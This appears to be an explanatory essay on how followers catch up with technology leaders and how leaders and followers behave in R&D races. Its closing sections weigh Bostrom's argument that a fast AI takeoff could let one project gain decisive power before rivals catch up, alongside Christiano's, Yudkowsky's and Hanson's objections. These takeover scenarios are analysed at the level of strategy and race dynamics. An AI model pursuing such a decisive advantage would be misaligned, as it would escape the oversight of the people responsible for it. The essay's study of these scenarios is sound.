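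Copying is also the normal way to improve. According to Comin and Mestieri (2014), the vast majority of companies and governments do no significant research, and their main concern is getting better technology that already exists.

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin 1995; journal version 1997) models a leading country that pays to invent new products and a follower that pays to copy them. Copying costs less than inventing at first, but it gets more expensive as fewer uncopied ideas remain. The follower therefore grows quickly while it is far behind and slows down as it gets closer. It settles at the distance where copying is just cheap enough for it to match the leader's growth.

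If the leader speeds up, the follower falls back until copying is cheap enough to keep pace again. How far it falls depends on how steeply the cost of copying rises as the follower gets closer to the leader. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) gives a simplified version in which the cost depends on the follower's level as a fraction of the leader's. If the frontier grows 50 times as fast and the follower keeps investing the same share of its output, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's becomes 50 times as large when the cost is proportional to that fraction, but only about 2.7 times as large when the cost rises with the fraction's fourth power.

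Barro and Sala-i-Martin also point out that weak intellectual property rights leave leaders with too little reason to invent, so easy copying may slow the frontier. Leaders copy too, and a leader that can quickly absorb its rivals' best ideas is harder to overtake. Cabral and Polak (2012), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Babies*, note that Microsoft's Excel owed much to an earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3.

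### The Nelson–Phelps model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why educated American farmers took up new methods sooner than their neighbours. Their model applies to any follower that learns from a moving frontier. Let T be the frontier's level and A the follower's. The follower continuously closes the gap between them at a rate c:

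dA/dt = c(T − A)

Dividing by A gives the follower's growth rate, c(T/A − 1), which is higher the further behind it is. If the follower is growing more slowly than the frontier, the ratio T/A rises, and that speeds the follower up. If it is growing faster, the ratio falls and the follower slows down. The ratio stops moving when both grow at the frontier's rate, g:

g = c(T/A − 1), so T/A = 1 + g/c

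The time lag is how long the frontier takes to grow by that ratio, which is ln(1 + g/c) / g.

Suppose c is 0.1, so the follower closes gaps at 10% a year. If the frontier grows at 2% a year, the leader settles at 1.2 times the follower's level, and the follower is about nine years behind. If the frontier instead grows at 100% a year (a continuous rate, which multiplies its level by about 2.7 each year), the ratio settles at 11, but the time lag falls to 2.4 years.

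When the frontier moves faster, the follower falls further behind the leader as a ratio but is fewer years behind. It still closes 10% of the gap each year, but the gap is now so large that the same 10% adds far more in absolute terms.

The lag can fall to 2.4 years even though copying is no faster. The equation amounts to giving every uncopied idea the same chance of being copied at each moment, with an average wait of ten years however fast the frontier grows. But when the frontier is growing at 100% a year, most ideas are recent, so a follower that has copied even a few of them already has as many ideas as the leader had 2.4 years ago. They aren't all the same ideas, because the follower has some of the newest and still lacks some old ones.

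The ratio also takes time to settle. If the frontier's growth rate jumped overnight from 2% to 100%, the leader would be about 3 times as capable as the follower after one year, 6 times after two and 8 times after three. After an 18-month takeoff, the ratio would be about 4.

Nelson and Phelps began with a simpler model, in which the follower adopts every technique after a fixed delay. They were dissatisfied with it because the delay ought to depend on how profitable the unadopted techniques are. The two models give very different results at high growth rates. With a fixed nine-year delay and a frontier growing at 100% a year, the leader would be about 9,000 times as capable as the follower, compared with 11 times in the model above. The model above would produce a nine-year delay at that growth rate only if copying were roughly 900 times slower.

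Coefficient Giving's forecast for poor countries after AI assumes a fixed delay in adoption. In its central scenario, the delay is ten years and growth in a fully automated economy reaches 18% a year, which leaves average income in the developing world at about a fifth of what immediate adoption would have produced. In the Nelson–Phelps model with c at 0.1, raising the frontier's growth from 2% to 18% would eventually multiply the ratio of frontier to follower income by only 2.3.

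Coefficient Giving's explanation of the lag also gives a reason to expect faster AI progress to shorten it. In its model, a country automates a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. A country where machines cost ten times as much relative to wages has to wait for machine costs to fall tenfold, which takes about ten years if they halve every three years. If faster AI progress made them halve every four months, the same country would wait about 13 months.

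### When copying has a top speed

In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower that is far enough behind can grow as fast as any frontier. Benhabib and Spiegel compare this with a logistic version, in which a follower that only copies grows at the rate c(1 − A/T), where A is the follower's level of technology and T is the frontier's. The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so the follower's growth can't exceed c. If the frontier grows faster than that, T/A rises without limit. A follower that also does research can keep pace with a somewhat faster frontier, because its own rate of discovery adds to c.

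Catch-up has a top speed because technology far more advanced than a follower's own can be hard to use. A country without reliable electricity gains little from the design of a modern chip factory, even though it has a great deal left to copy.

Benhabib and Spiegel join the two versions with an exponent, s:

follower's growth rate = (c/s)(1 − (A/T)^s)

This is the Nelson–Phelps model when s is −1 and the logistic model when s is 1. As s approaches zero, the ratio settles at e^(g/c), so the time lag is 1/c whatever the frontier's growth rate. For a follower that only copies, a faster frontier shortens the time lag if s is negative and lengthens it if s is positive.

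The table gives the settled ratio and time lag with c at 0.1.

| Frontier's growth per year | Nelson–Phelps (s = −1) | Borderline (s = 0) | Logistic (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2; 9 years | 1.2; 10 years | 1.25; 11 years |
| 5% | 1.5; 8 years | 1.6; 10 years | 2; 14 years |
| 9% | 1.9; 7 years | 2.5; 10 years | 10; 26 years |
| 100% | 11; 2.4 years | 22,000; 10 years | both grow without limit |

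At 2% growth the three versions are almost identical, so they are hard to tell apart using evidence from a slow-moving frontier. In the logistic version at 100% growth, the follower would take about ten years to copy each year of the leader's progress.

Benhabib and Spiegel estimated s from the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. Their central estimates were 2.3 and 3.2, depending on the specification, which suggest that catch-up has a top speed. They calculated that a country needed its adults to average 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 did fall further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had become better educated.

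The evidence for a positive s is fairly weak. The estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and when Benhabib and Spiegel used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, they could no longer rule out zero. They also checked the threshold against the same growth records they had used to find it, and they say this isn't a formal test. Still, some countries did fall further behind the leader, which can't go on indefinitely in the Nelson–Phelps version.

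Absorptive capacity is economists' term for a follower's ability to recognise, understand and use other people's knowledge. Schooling builds it, and so does doing research, because people who work on a problem can more easily understand someone else's solution. In a model by Peter Howitt and David Mayer-Foulkes, the skills needed to absorb new technology rise as the frontier advances, and countries separate into three groups. Some do research at the frontier, some grow at the same pace by adapting what others invent, and the rest stagnate. A country can fall into the last group even if its skills haven't declined, because the skills it needs have risen.

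Distance to the frontier also affects which strategy works. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti argue that a country far behind can do well with large investments by established firms, even under mediocre managers, because it mostly needs to install known technology. Close to the frontier there is less to copy, so picking the people best at innovating matters more. A country that keeps its copying institutions for too long can get stuck short of the frontier. A distant follower's fast catch-up is therefore poor evidence that it will overtake the leader.

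### Adoption lags and intensity of use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured the copying of 25 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology, they plotted its spread in each country and compared the curves. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and the size of the shift gives the adoption lag. A curve that stays lower in the long run means the country uses the technology less intensively, even allowing for its income.

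The average adoption lag has fallen from 130 years for mechanised spindles, invented in 1779, to 49 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Lags fell faster outside the West than within it, so the difference in lags between rich and poor countries narrowed. Part of the fall may be an artefact, since nobody can yet observe a fifty-year lag for a technology invented in 1983.

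However, relative to Western countries, the rest of the world uses newer technologies less intensively than older ones, and this gap widens by about half a per cent for each year later that a technology was invented. A country may get its first tractors sooner than it once would have, yet never have nearly as many per farm as Western countries do.

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a growth model to see how much each contributed to the income gap. In the model, the Industrial Revolution raises the frontier's growth from 0.2% a year to 2%. When they held lags and intensity at their early levels, this acceleration alone made the ratio of Western to non-Western income 2.1 times as large by 2000. The fixed-lag formula gives almost the same result when applied to the 42-year difference in lags they estimate for 1820. When they let lags shrink as they actually did but held intensity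 constant, the income ratio in 2000 was almost back to its 1820 level. With both trends included, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, about three quarters of the rise in the historical data.

Faster copying roughly cancelled the effect of a tenfold faster frontier, though it took until the end of the twentieth century. That is encouraging for followers, but Comin and Mestieri didn't test whether the faster frontier caused the shorter lags, and cheaper transport and communication could have shortened them anyway. Comin and Mestieri also couldn't explain the divergence in intensity. For instance, they found no sign that newer technologies need more capital.

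Coefficient Giving suggests that wages will affect where AI is adopted. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle but loses money if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe. A similar gap in use could open up between AI developers. A follower might match the leader's best model within months but have only enough chips to run a tenth as many copies, so its time lag would understate how far behind it was.

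### Whether AI speeds up copying

All these results depend on what happens to c. If copying speeds up by the same factor as the frontier, g/c stays the same, and so does the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, while the time lag shrinks in proportion to the speedup. In the earlier example, raising c along with g would keep the leader at 1.2 times the follower's level and reduce a nine-year lag to under ten weeks.

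AI developers already copy much faster than countries do. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models. If capability doubles every year and the follower makes all its progress by copying, that lag implies a c of about 2.7 a year in the Nelson–Phelps formula, which means the follower takes four and a half months on average to acquire an idea. This probably overstates the speed of copying, because the developers of open models also make discoveries themselves.

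Now suppose the frontier moves ten times faster. The ratio and the lag depend on how much copying speeds up:

| Speed of copying | Capability ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Today's values, for comparison | 1.3 | 4 months |
| Unchanged | 3.6 | 67 days |
| Three times as fast | 1.9 | 33 days |
| Ten times as fast | 1.3 | 12 days |

Here the ratio would settle within months because copying is already quick. But if copying has a top speed, as in the logistic version, the same four-month lag implies that the faster frontier would exceed it. Copying would have to become about twice as fast just to keep the follower from falling permanently behind.

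There are good reasons to expect imitation to speed up somewhat. A follower can use an AI system that writes and tests research code to reproduce a rival's result, and reproduction may be easier to automate than discovery because the follower knows what it is aiming for. Distillation could also improve, since a stronger model gives a rival better material to train on. If the leader rents out its newest system, the follower can use that system to do the copying.

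Other parts of copying would speed up less. A follower still needs chips to train its own version, and AI doesn't speed up their delivery. A follower that can't rent the leader's best system has to do the copying with a weaker one. The leader can also restrict access to its outputs, or use a new model internally for a while before anyone outside sees it.

Even a short delay of this kind can matter a lot. Suppose the follower is four months behind today because the leader waits two months before releasing a model and the follower takes another two to copy it. If the frontier and copying both become ten times faster, but the leader still waits two months before each release, the follower's lag falls to about 67 days. The leader becomes about 3.6 times as capable as the follower, almost exactly the result if copying hadn't sped up at all.

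## Whether leaders or followers try harder in research races

The Nelson–Phelps model takes as given how fast a follower copies. But real developers choose how much to spend on research, and their position in the race affects what that spending is worth to them. The leader's time lead tends to lengthen if it spends more than the follower, and to shrink or pass to the follower if it spends less.

Economists have studied whether leaders or followers try harder mainly through patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery gets exclusive rights to it. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) describes two patterns. Under increasing dominance, the leader invests more and tends to pull further ahead. Under action-reaction, the follower invests more, so the gap closes or the firms swap places. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen 1989) calls the question of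 which firm invests more the Avis question, after the car-rental company that advertised itself as the number two that tried harder.

### Monopolists and challengers

In an invented example, one firm has a market to itself and earns $80 million a year. A challenger can enter only by making a new discovery before the incumbent does. The table gives each firm's yearly profit after the discovery, in millions of dollars.

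| Discovery | If the incumbent wins | If the challenger wins |
|---|---|---|
| Modest improvement | Incumbent 100, challenger 0 | Incumbent 30, challenger 40 |
| Makes the old product obsolete | Incumbent 200, challenger 0 | Incumbent 0, challenger 200 |

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the incumbent should win races like the one in the first row. Winning is worth $70 million a year to the incumbent (100 minus 30) but $40 million to the challenger. The incumbent has more at stake because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms do together. They modelled the race as an auction, so the incumbent outbids the challenger for the patent and keeps its monopoly.

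Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983 for discoveries like the one in the second row. Winning that race is worth $200 million a year to either firm, but the incumbent keeps earning $80 million a year until one of them succeeds. Speeding up its own research would end those profits sooner, so the incumbent has less reason to hurry. In Reinganum's model, spending more raises a firm's chance of success at each moment but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Suppose firms discount future profits at 10% a year, the cost of research rises with the square of its speed, and costs are set so that the discovery takes about seven years. The challenger then spends about $65 million a year against the incumbent's $43 million, and has a 55% chance of winning.

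Reinganum thought uncertainty explained why her results differed from Gilbert and Newbery's. Vickers gives more weight to the order of moves. Gilbert and Newbery's auction has the same outcome as a game in which the incumbent commits its research budget first, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time.

Shutting out a challenger also costs more when there are several ways into the market. Suppose profits are those in the first row, and either of two separate discoveries would let the challenger in. The incumbent has to outbid the challenger for both, spending the equivalent of $80 million a year to protect $70 million.

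### How competition for customers affects the race

Vickers modelled a series of races between two firms, in which each new technology is better than any before it and whoever wins it takes the lead. The firms consider later races when deciding what to bid.

Suppose the leader can make its product for $11 and the follower for $12, and they are competing for a technology that would cut the cost to $10. Customers buy nothing at $22 and one more unit for each dollar the price falls below that. The table shows what winning is worth to each firm if this is the last race in the series.

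| How the firms compete | Value to the leader | Value to the follower | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| By undercutting each other's prices | 20 | 11 | Leader |
| By choosing how much to produce | 10.7 | 11.7 | Follower |

When firms compete on price, the cheaper producer takes the whole market and the other earns nothing. The leader will spend a lot to avoid that, and a two-dollar cost advantage earns it nearly twice as much as a one-dollar advantage would earn the follower. When firms instead choose quantities and let the price adjust, the costlier producer still makes some profit, so the leader can tolerate losing for a while. The follower, however, badly wants to avoid falling two steps behind.

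Vickers proves that these patterns can persist through the whole series. If the firm behind always earns nothing, the leader wins every race. If the two firms together always earn more when the gap between them is small, the follower wins every race, so the firms take turns in front. Fierce competition for customers can therefore keep one firm ahead, while gentler competition lets the lead change hands. Vickers presents the link to real markets as a conjecture. Price competition may not always settle who leads. Harrington, Iskhakov and colleagues (2010) model firms that compete on price and still invest in the hope of leapfrogging each other.

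The same logic applies when the gap changes gradually. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) describes a race in which each firm's effort affects the gap, which tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff. If a monopoly earns more than two equal rivals combined, that favours the leader. But the combined payoff also includes what both firms spend on research, so the gap can move towards positions where they spend less. In the paper's simulations, this second effect can reinforce itself, so that the laggard works harder than the leader even when everything else favours the leader.

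### When the follower gives up

A follower may give up because it sees no realistic chance of winning. Vickers and Christopher Harris modelled a race in which two firms take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line, with no luck involved. Once one firm is far enough ahead, the other stops trying, and the leader carries on as if it had no rival.

A firm that values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently than its rival can make the rival give up, even if the firm is further from the finish. The rival makes no effort because it expects the firm to outdo any reasonable attempt.

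Luck makes the result less extreme. Vickers also analyzed a race in which the first firm to complete three stages of research wins, and more effort makes each stage likely to finish sooner. The table gives each firm's effort in arbitrary units, and these efforts determine the chances of winning.

| Stages left: leader, follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
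| 3, 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2, 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

The firms try hardest when they are level and close to the end of the race. As soon as one pulls ahead, the other cuts its effort by roughly a third, and the leader usually wins. But if the follower gets lucky and catches up, both work harder than before.

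Leaders can have an advantage even if a monopoly earns no more than two rivals would together. In Rasmusen's model, two players divide a fixed total, and the leader still tries harder than the follower in every period except the last. Both players work hardest when they are level, so the leader avoids a period of intense competition by staying ahead, while a follower that catches up faces one.

Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, fixes both firms' research budgets and lets them choose only what to work on. A follower that takes the same approach as the leader will succeed or fail along with it, so it can't catch up that way. It tends to gamble on a different approach, even a slightly less promising one, and on average it falls further behind. Cabral proves this for two firms and approaches that are almost equally good. If one approach is much better, both firms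 take it.

### When the leader can ease off

In Vickers's three-stage race, research that hasn't yet completed a stage gives a firm no advantage. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, assumes instead that a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on both its current effort and the knowledge it has built up from past research. A leader with a large stock of knowledge might succeed soon even if it spends little today, so it can save money. The follower has less knowledge to rely on, so it spends more.

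The follower spends more than the leader throughout the race when each extra bit of knowledge adds the same amount to the chance of success as the last bit did, or less. If each extra bit adds more than the last, the follower spends less than the leader early on and more only later. This second case may be more relevant to a takeoff, since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A follower that spends more isn't necessarily the favourite, because the leader still has the knowledge it has built up.

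Doraszelski cites four empirical studies, published between 1973 and 1997, as evidence that firms that fall behind at least sometimes try to catch up. The paper also cites the race to sequence the human genome, in which Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998 from well behind. The public project moved its target date up from 2005 to 2003 and sped up sharply, but by Doraszelski's account Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000. Celera's persistence fits the model, but the public project does not appear to have eased off while it was ahead.

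In other industries, early leaders have sometimes extended their lead and sometimes lost it. *Innovation and the Emergence of Market Dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 1999) notes that VHS turned a small initial advantage over Betamax into a large one, while IBM lost its early lead in mainframe computers to newer firms in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper also explains why the size of each improvement matters. When firms improve a little at a time, the leader often gains more because it can spread each improvement over more sales. But if the same spending takes any firm to the same new level, the follower gets a bigger improvement for its money.

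### What faster research does to effort

Suppose a year's research spending buys s times as much progress as it used to. Each firm's yearly profit depends on who is ahead and by how much, just as before.

Let V be the value of a firm's current position, r its discount rate, π its yearly profit and c its yearly research spending. It completes steps at the rate u, each of which raises the value of its position by ΔV. Its rival completes steps at the rate u′, each of which changes that value by ΔV′, usually for the worse. After the speed-up, both rates are multiplied by s:

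rV = π − c + s·u·ΔV + s·u′·ΔV′

Now define W as s times V and substitute:

(r/s)W = π − c + u·ΔW + u′·ΔW′

This is the equation for the original race, except that the discount rate is r/s. Firms therefore spend as much each year as they would in the original race if they were s times as patient. If research becomes ten times as productive, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year behaves like one that discounts it at 1%. The rewards of a lead several steps away arrive sooner, so impatience matters less.

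In Reinganum's race, faster research removes most of the challenger's advantage. When research is ten times as productive, both firms also spend far more on it, and the expected wait for the discovery in the earlier example falls from about seven years to four weeks. The incumbent's existing profits would last only a few weeks anyway, so it has little reason to hold back on research to protect them. The challenger's chance of winning falls from 55% to just over 50%.

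Some of the other results don't change. In Vickers's series of races, the type of competition determines the pattern at any discount rate. The three-stage race has no discounting, and faster research would raise both firms' efforts in proportion, leaving the odds in the table unchanged.

The clearest case for the leader comes from Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*. They wanted to know what happens when interest rates fall towards zero, which by the argument above is equivalent to research speeding up. In their simplest example, two firms share a yearly profit of 1 equally when they are level. A firm that is one step ahead takes all of it, and a firm that gets two steps ahead keeps it for ever. Solving their equations for the case where one firm is a step ahead gives these levels of effort:

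| Discount rate | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's effort divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 38 | 19 | 2.0 |

An impatient follower works harder than the leader, because catching up would immediately earn it half the profit, while the leader already has all of it. A patient leader cares more about making its lead permanent. Both firms also know that if they were level again, they would compete hard for a very valuable prize, which discourages the follower and gives the leader another reason to move further ahead. In the fuller version of the model, where no lead is automatically permanent, a patient follower that falls far enough behind stops investing, while the leader keeps investing for a while to make its lead safer.

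Most of the change in relative effort comes before research gets very fast. At a discount rate of 30%, where the leader completes about one step a year, the leader already works 1.4 times as hard as the follower. Making research thirty times faster from there raises that ratio only to about two. If firms were already patient by their industry's standards when a takeoff began, the takeoff would strengthen the leader's incentive, but that alone wouldn't transform the race.

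The result also depends on the follower having to catch up one step at a time. If it can always jump past the leader, it avoids the costly competition in between. Liu and colleagues show that their simple result still holds if such jumps happen only sometimes. Athey and Schmutzler add that patience can work against dominance when more than two firms compete and each adjusts its plans as the race unfolds. They are most confident in their prediction of dominance when firms are short-sighted or commit to their plans in advance.

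If the winner gets a fixed prize, paid once, instead of a yearly income, making research s times as productive is equivalent to dividing the discount rate by s and multiplying the prize by s. In one of Doraszelski's examples, each firm responds to its rival's learning by cutting its own research, but if the prize is a hundred times larger, it responds by spending more. Followers might therefore be harder to discourage in a faster race for a fixed prize.

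The rescaling works only if everything in the race speeds up by the same factor. In Liu and colleagues' full model, followers also catch up at a fixed rate even if they invest nothing, because technology spreads. If research becomes ten times as productive but this catch-up does not speed up, it becomes a tenth as fast relative to the rest of the race, which helps the leader further.

Costs may not behave as assumed either. If each step costs as much as before but takes a tenth of the time, yearly research costs rise tenfold. A lead that lasts three steps then earns a tenth as much, while a permanent lead is still worth the same. Firms would have less reason to pay for a brief lead and relatively more reason to seek a lasting one.

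### How well the models fit AI developers

AI models improve in large steps, and a new company can often skip some of them. It can train a system close to the frontier without reproducing every earlier one, and may reach a similar level with similar spending. By Athey and Schmutzler's argument, this helps followers, and it weakens the assumption Liu and colleagues rely on. A takeoff could make that assumption more realistic, because if each system does much of the research for the next, a follower may have to build the intermediate systems itself unless it can copy, rent or steal a better one.

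The models also assume that a firm can pay for any research that looks worthwhile. AI developers depend heavily on outside investors, so investors' willingness to pay may matter more than the developer's own incentives. A follower might have good reason to outspend the leader but be unable to raise the money. Liu and colleagues expect that higher borrowing costs for followers would strengthen their result, and a leader that can reinvest its revenue has a further advantage. But investors who want a stake in the industry may keep funding a company that is well behind.

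Competition for customers is hard to classify. Companies that sell access to similar models can undercut each other, and Vickers expects the leader to dominate in that case. But if chips are scarce, the leader can't serve everyone, and a follower with a slightly worse model can still sell what it can produce. The follower then still earns some profit, which is closer to the conditions for action-reaction.

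For two private firms that have to advance one step at a time, a faster race probably makes the leader try harder relative to the follower. Current AI development fits that description only loosely, because it involves several serious competitors that can take different routes to similar capabilities. The models give no firm reason to think followers would give up.

Governments may not be racing for profit. In Harris and Vickers's race, a state that values the prize highly enough, or is patient enough, could keep going from a position where a company would quit. If the state cares mainly about military power, it is irrelevant that a monopoly earns more than two competitors. The leader would still have some advantages, since Rasmusen and Cabral both find them in contests over a fixed total.

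A government might also care less about getting a technology than about stopping its rival from getting it first. Harris and Vickers modelled this case separately and found that wanting only to block the other side gives a player some strategic advantage. They had in mind an incumbent monopolist defending its market, but the blocker could also be a country that is behind. Such a country might keep spending on AI even if it expected to earn nothing from it.

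## The argument that a fast takeoff ends before rivals catch up

In the race models, both developers compete at the same time. But if a takeoff is short enough, the leader could finish it before the follower starts, and the follower's willingness to spend would no longer matter. Bostrom makes this argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom defines a takeoff as starting when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general reasoning and ending at "strong superintelligence", which far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Rival projects for strategically important technologies have typically been a few months to a few years apart. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will therefore almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get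 far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either outcome.

### Gaps in past technology races

Bostrom's gaps come from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The last column, from the same table in his book, adds the third country to finish each race.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
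| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

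The average gap is about 26 months, but three of the six gaps were four months or less and the other three were at least three years. In the latter three, a takeoff lasting either six months or two years would have ended before the second country started.

Bostrom calls the gaps approximate and somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on which achievements count as equivalent. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb ends with a 1955 test, the first Soviet test in which fusion supplied most of the power. But the Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, about nine months after the American test. Six contests between two superpowers are also a small and unusual sample.

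Large software projects would make a better comparison with AI, but Bostrom found their lags hard to measure, because developers release them in stages and rival products do different things. In a clearer case, from mathematics, British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind public-key encryption by the early 1970s, several years before academics independently discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

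### The chance of finishing alone

The leader finishes alone if the gap to the next project is longer than the takeoff. Suppose gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and longer ones get steadily rarer. If the takeoff lasts L months and the average gap is m months, the leader's chance of finishing before the follower starts is

P = e^(−L/m)

The exponential shape is a simplifying assumption. The table shows how the chance varies with the length of the takeoff, the typical gap and the number of rivals.

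| Rivals and average lag behind the leader | Two-week takeoff | Six-month takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, 26 months (the average of Bostrom's six races) | 98% | 79% | 39% |
| One rival, six months | 93% | 37% | 2% |
| One rival, two months | 79% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Five rivals, six months each | 68% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The last row assumes that the five rivals' lags are independent, so the closest rival is on average only 1.2 months behind. In a case Bostrom considers, projects' completion times follow a bell curve, and the gap shrinks much more slowly as the number of projects grows. If two projects would be six months apart on average, the leader among six would be about 3.3 months ahead of the next, and the leader among a hundred about 1.9 months. Bostrom also expects only a handful of well-funded contenders. In the six historical races, the third country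 always took at least two years longer than the second.

Bostrom doubts that gaps between teams will shrink to nothing, even if rivals watch each other closely. Some teams will have better staff or better luck, and switching to a competitor's superior approach could take many months. In Grace's reading group, one participant objected that a government able to read the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the code might be written for different computers, and that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost.

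The leader also may not need to finish before the follower starts. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover", where the AI begins to do most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover. A gap of only three months would be enough for the leader to finish before the follower reaches the crossover. If the average gap is six months, the chance of a gap that long is 61%, compared with 14% for a gap longer than the whole takeoff.

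Even a very small lead could matter if capability grows fast enough near the end of the takeoff. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an AI becomes a thousand times more capable in the 18 months after the crossover, with most of that growth at the end. When the leader reaches that level, a rival two weeks behind would have improved only about fiftyfold. Bostrom adds that growth would have to depart from this path as the AI neared physical limits.

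In the formula, the leader's chance of finishing alone depends only on the ratio of the takeoff's length to the average gap, so it stays the same if whatever speeds up the takeoff shortens the gaps by the same factor. Bostrom's gaps come from decades when research went at human speed. If AI made everyone's research ten times faster before the takeoff began, a six-month gap could shrink to 18 days. The leader's chance of finishing a two-week takeoff alone would then fall from 93% to 46%. The argument is therefore strongest if the acceleration comes suddenly, before the gaps have shrunk.

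### Whether there is a starting line

Paul Christiano expects the acceleration to be gradual. In the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate, he argues that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will have nearly as much economic and military effect. Rivals would be using these earlier systems too, so they would already be speeding up before the leader's takeoff began.

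It would also be hard to say when the takeoff began. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes nuclear weapons as a binary technology, which a country either has or lacks. Human-level AI is less clear-cut, and Bostrom accepts in an endnote that a system may pass such milestones gradually, by outperforming people at more and more tasks.

The same forecast can give different answers depending on which milestone marks the start of takeoff. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do them all, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. If takeoff starts at 20%, it lasts up to four years, and with an average gap of six months between the leader and its rival, the leader has almost no chance of finishing before its rival reaches the 20% mark. If takeoff starts at 100%, it lasts at most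 a year, and with the same average gap the leader has at least a 14% chance of finishing before its rival reaches that mark.

In *AMA*, a 2021 online question session, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 25%, but warned that he had made up the figure on the spot. The figure uses his own test for a fast takeoff, which is based on how quickly world output doubles and is looser than Bostrom's.

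The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the 2021 debate, thinks gradual technical progress can still have sudden effects. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to being able to but still couldn't. Yudkowsky also points to chimpanzees, whose brains have most of the features of human brains but which have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano argues in his essay that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas developers will try to make every version of their AI useful. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still produced a small design change that led to a huge range of abilities, so AI researchers might find one too.

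A threshold of this kind would turn a small technical lead into a large difference in power, but it wouldn't delay the follower. A second team two days behind the builders of the first reactor would have had a working reactor two days after them. A threshold leaves a single winner only if the leader's AI can do something decisive after crossing it and before the follower crosses too.

AI development up to late 2026 looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. AI already does part of Anthropic's research, and downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he expects any sudden jump to have precursors that seem obvious afterwards.

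### Whether one project can outpace the world

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could pull so far ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson comparing a "local" explosion to the plot of a super-villain comic. In that scenario, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources discovers a powerful new AI design and keeps it secret. Within days to months, its AI becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together.

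Hanson thinks that brains, like cities and economies, work well because they contain a lot of useful detail, and that their overall design matters less. A single team would struggle to produce all that detail, so it would need ideas, software and equipment from the wider economy, which its rivals could often get too. He also believes better hardware drives most progress in algorithms. The study of language models by Mertens and colleagues offers some support for the importance of hardware, though those models date from a period when people did most of the research.

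Bostrom's crossover doesn't answer this objection. An AI reaches it when its own contribution to its improvement exceeds everything that its developers and the outside world contribute:

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

The last term counts only outside work that improves this particular system. It is close to zero for a completely isolated project, which makes the crossover easier to reach. Such a project could pass the crossover while still improving more slowly than rivals that draw on research from everywhere. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier discussion in the same reading group, also objects that a promising project may attract much more effort without coming close to matching the world.

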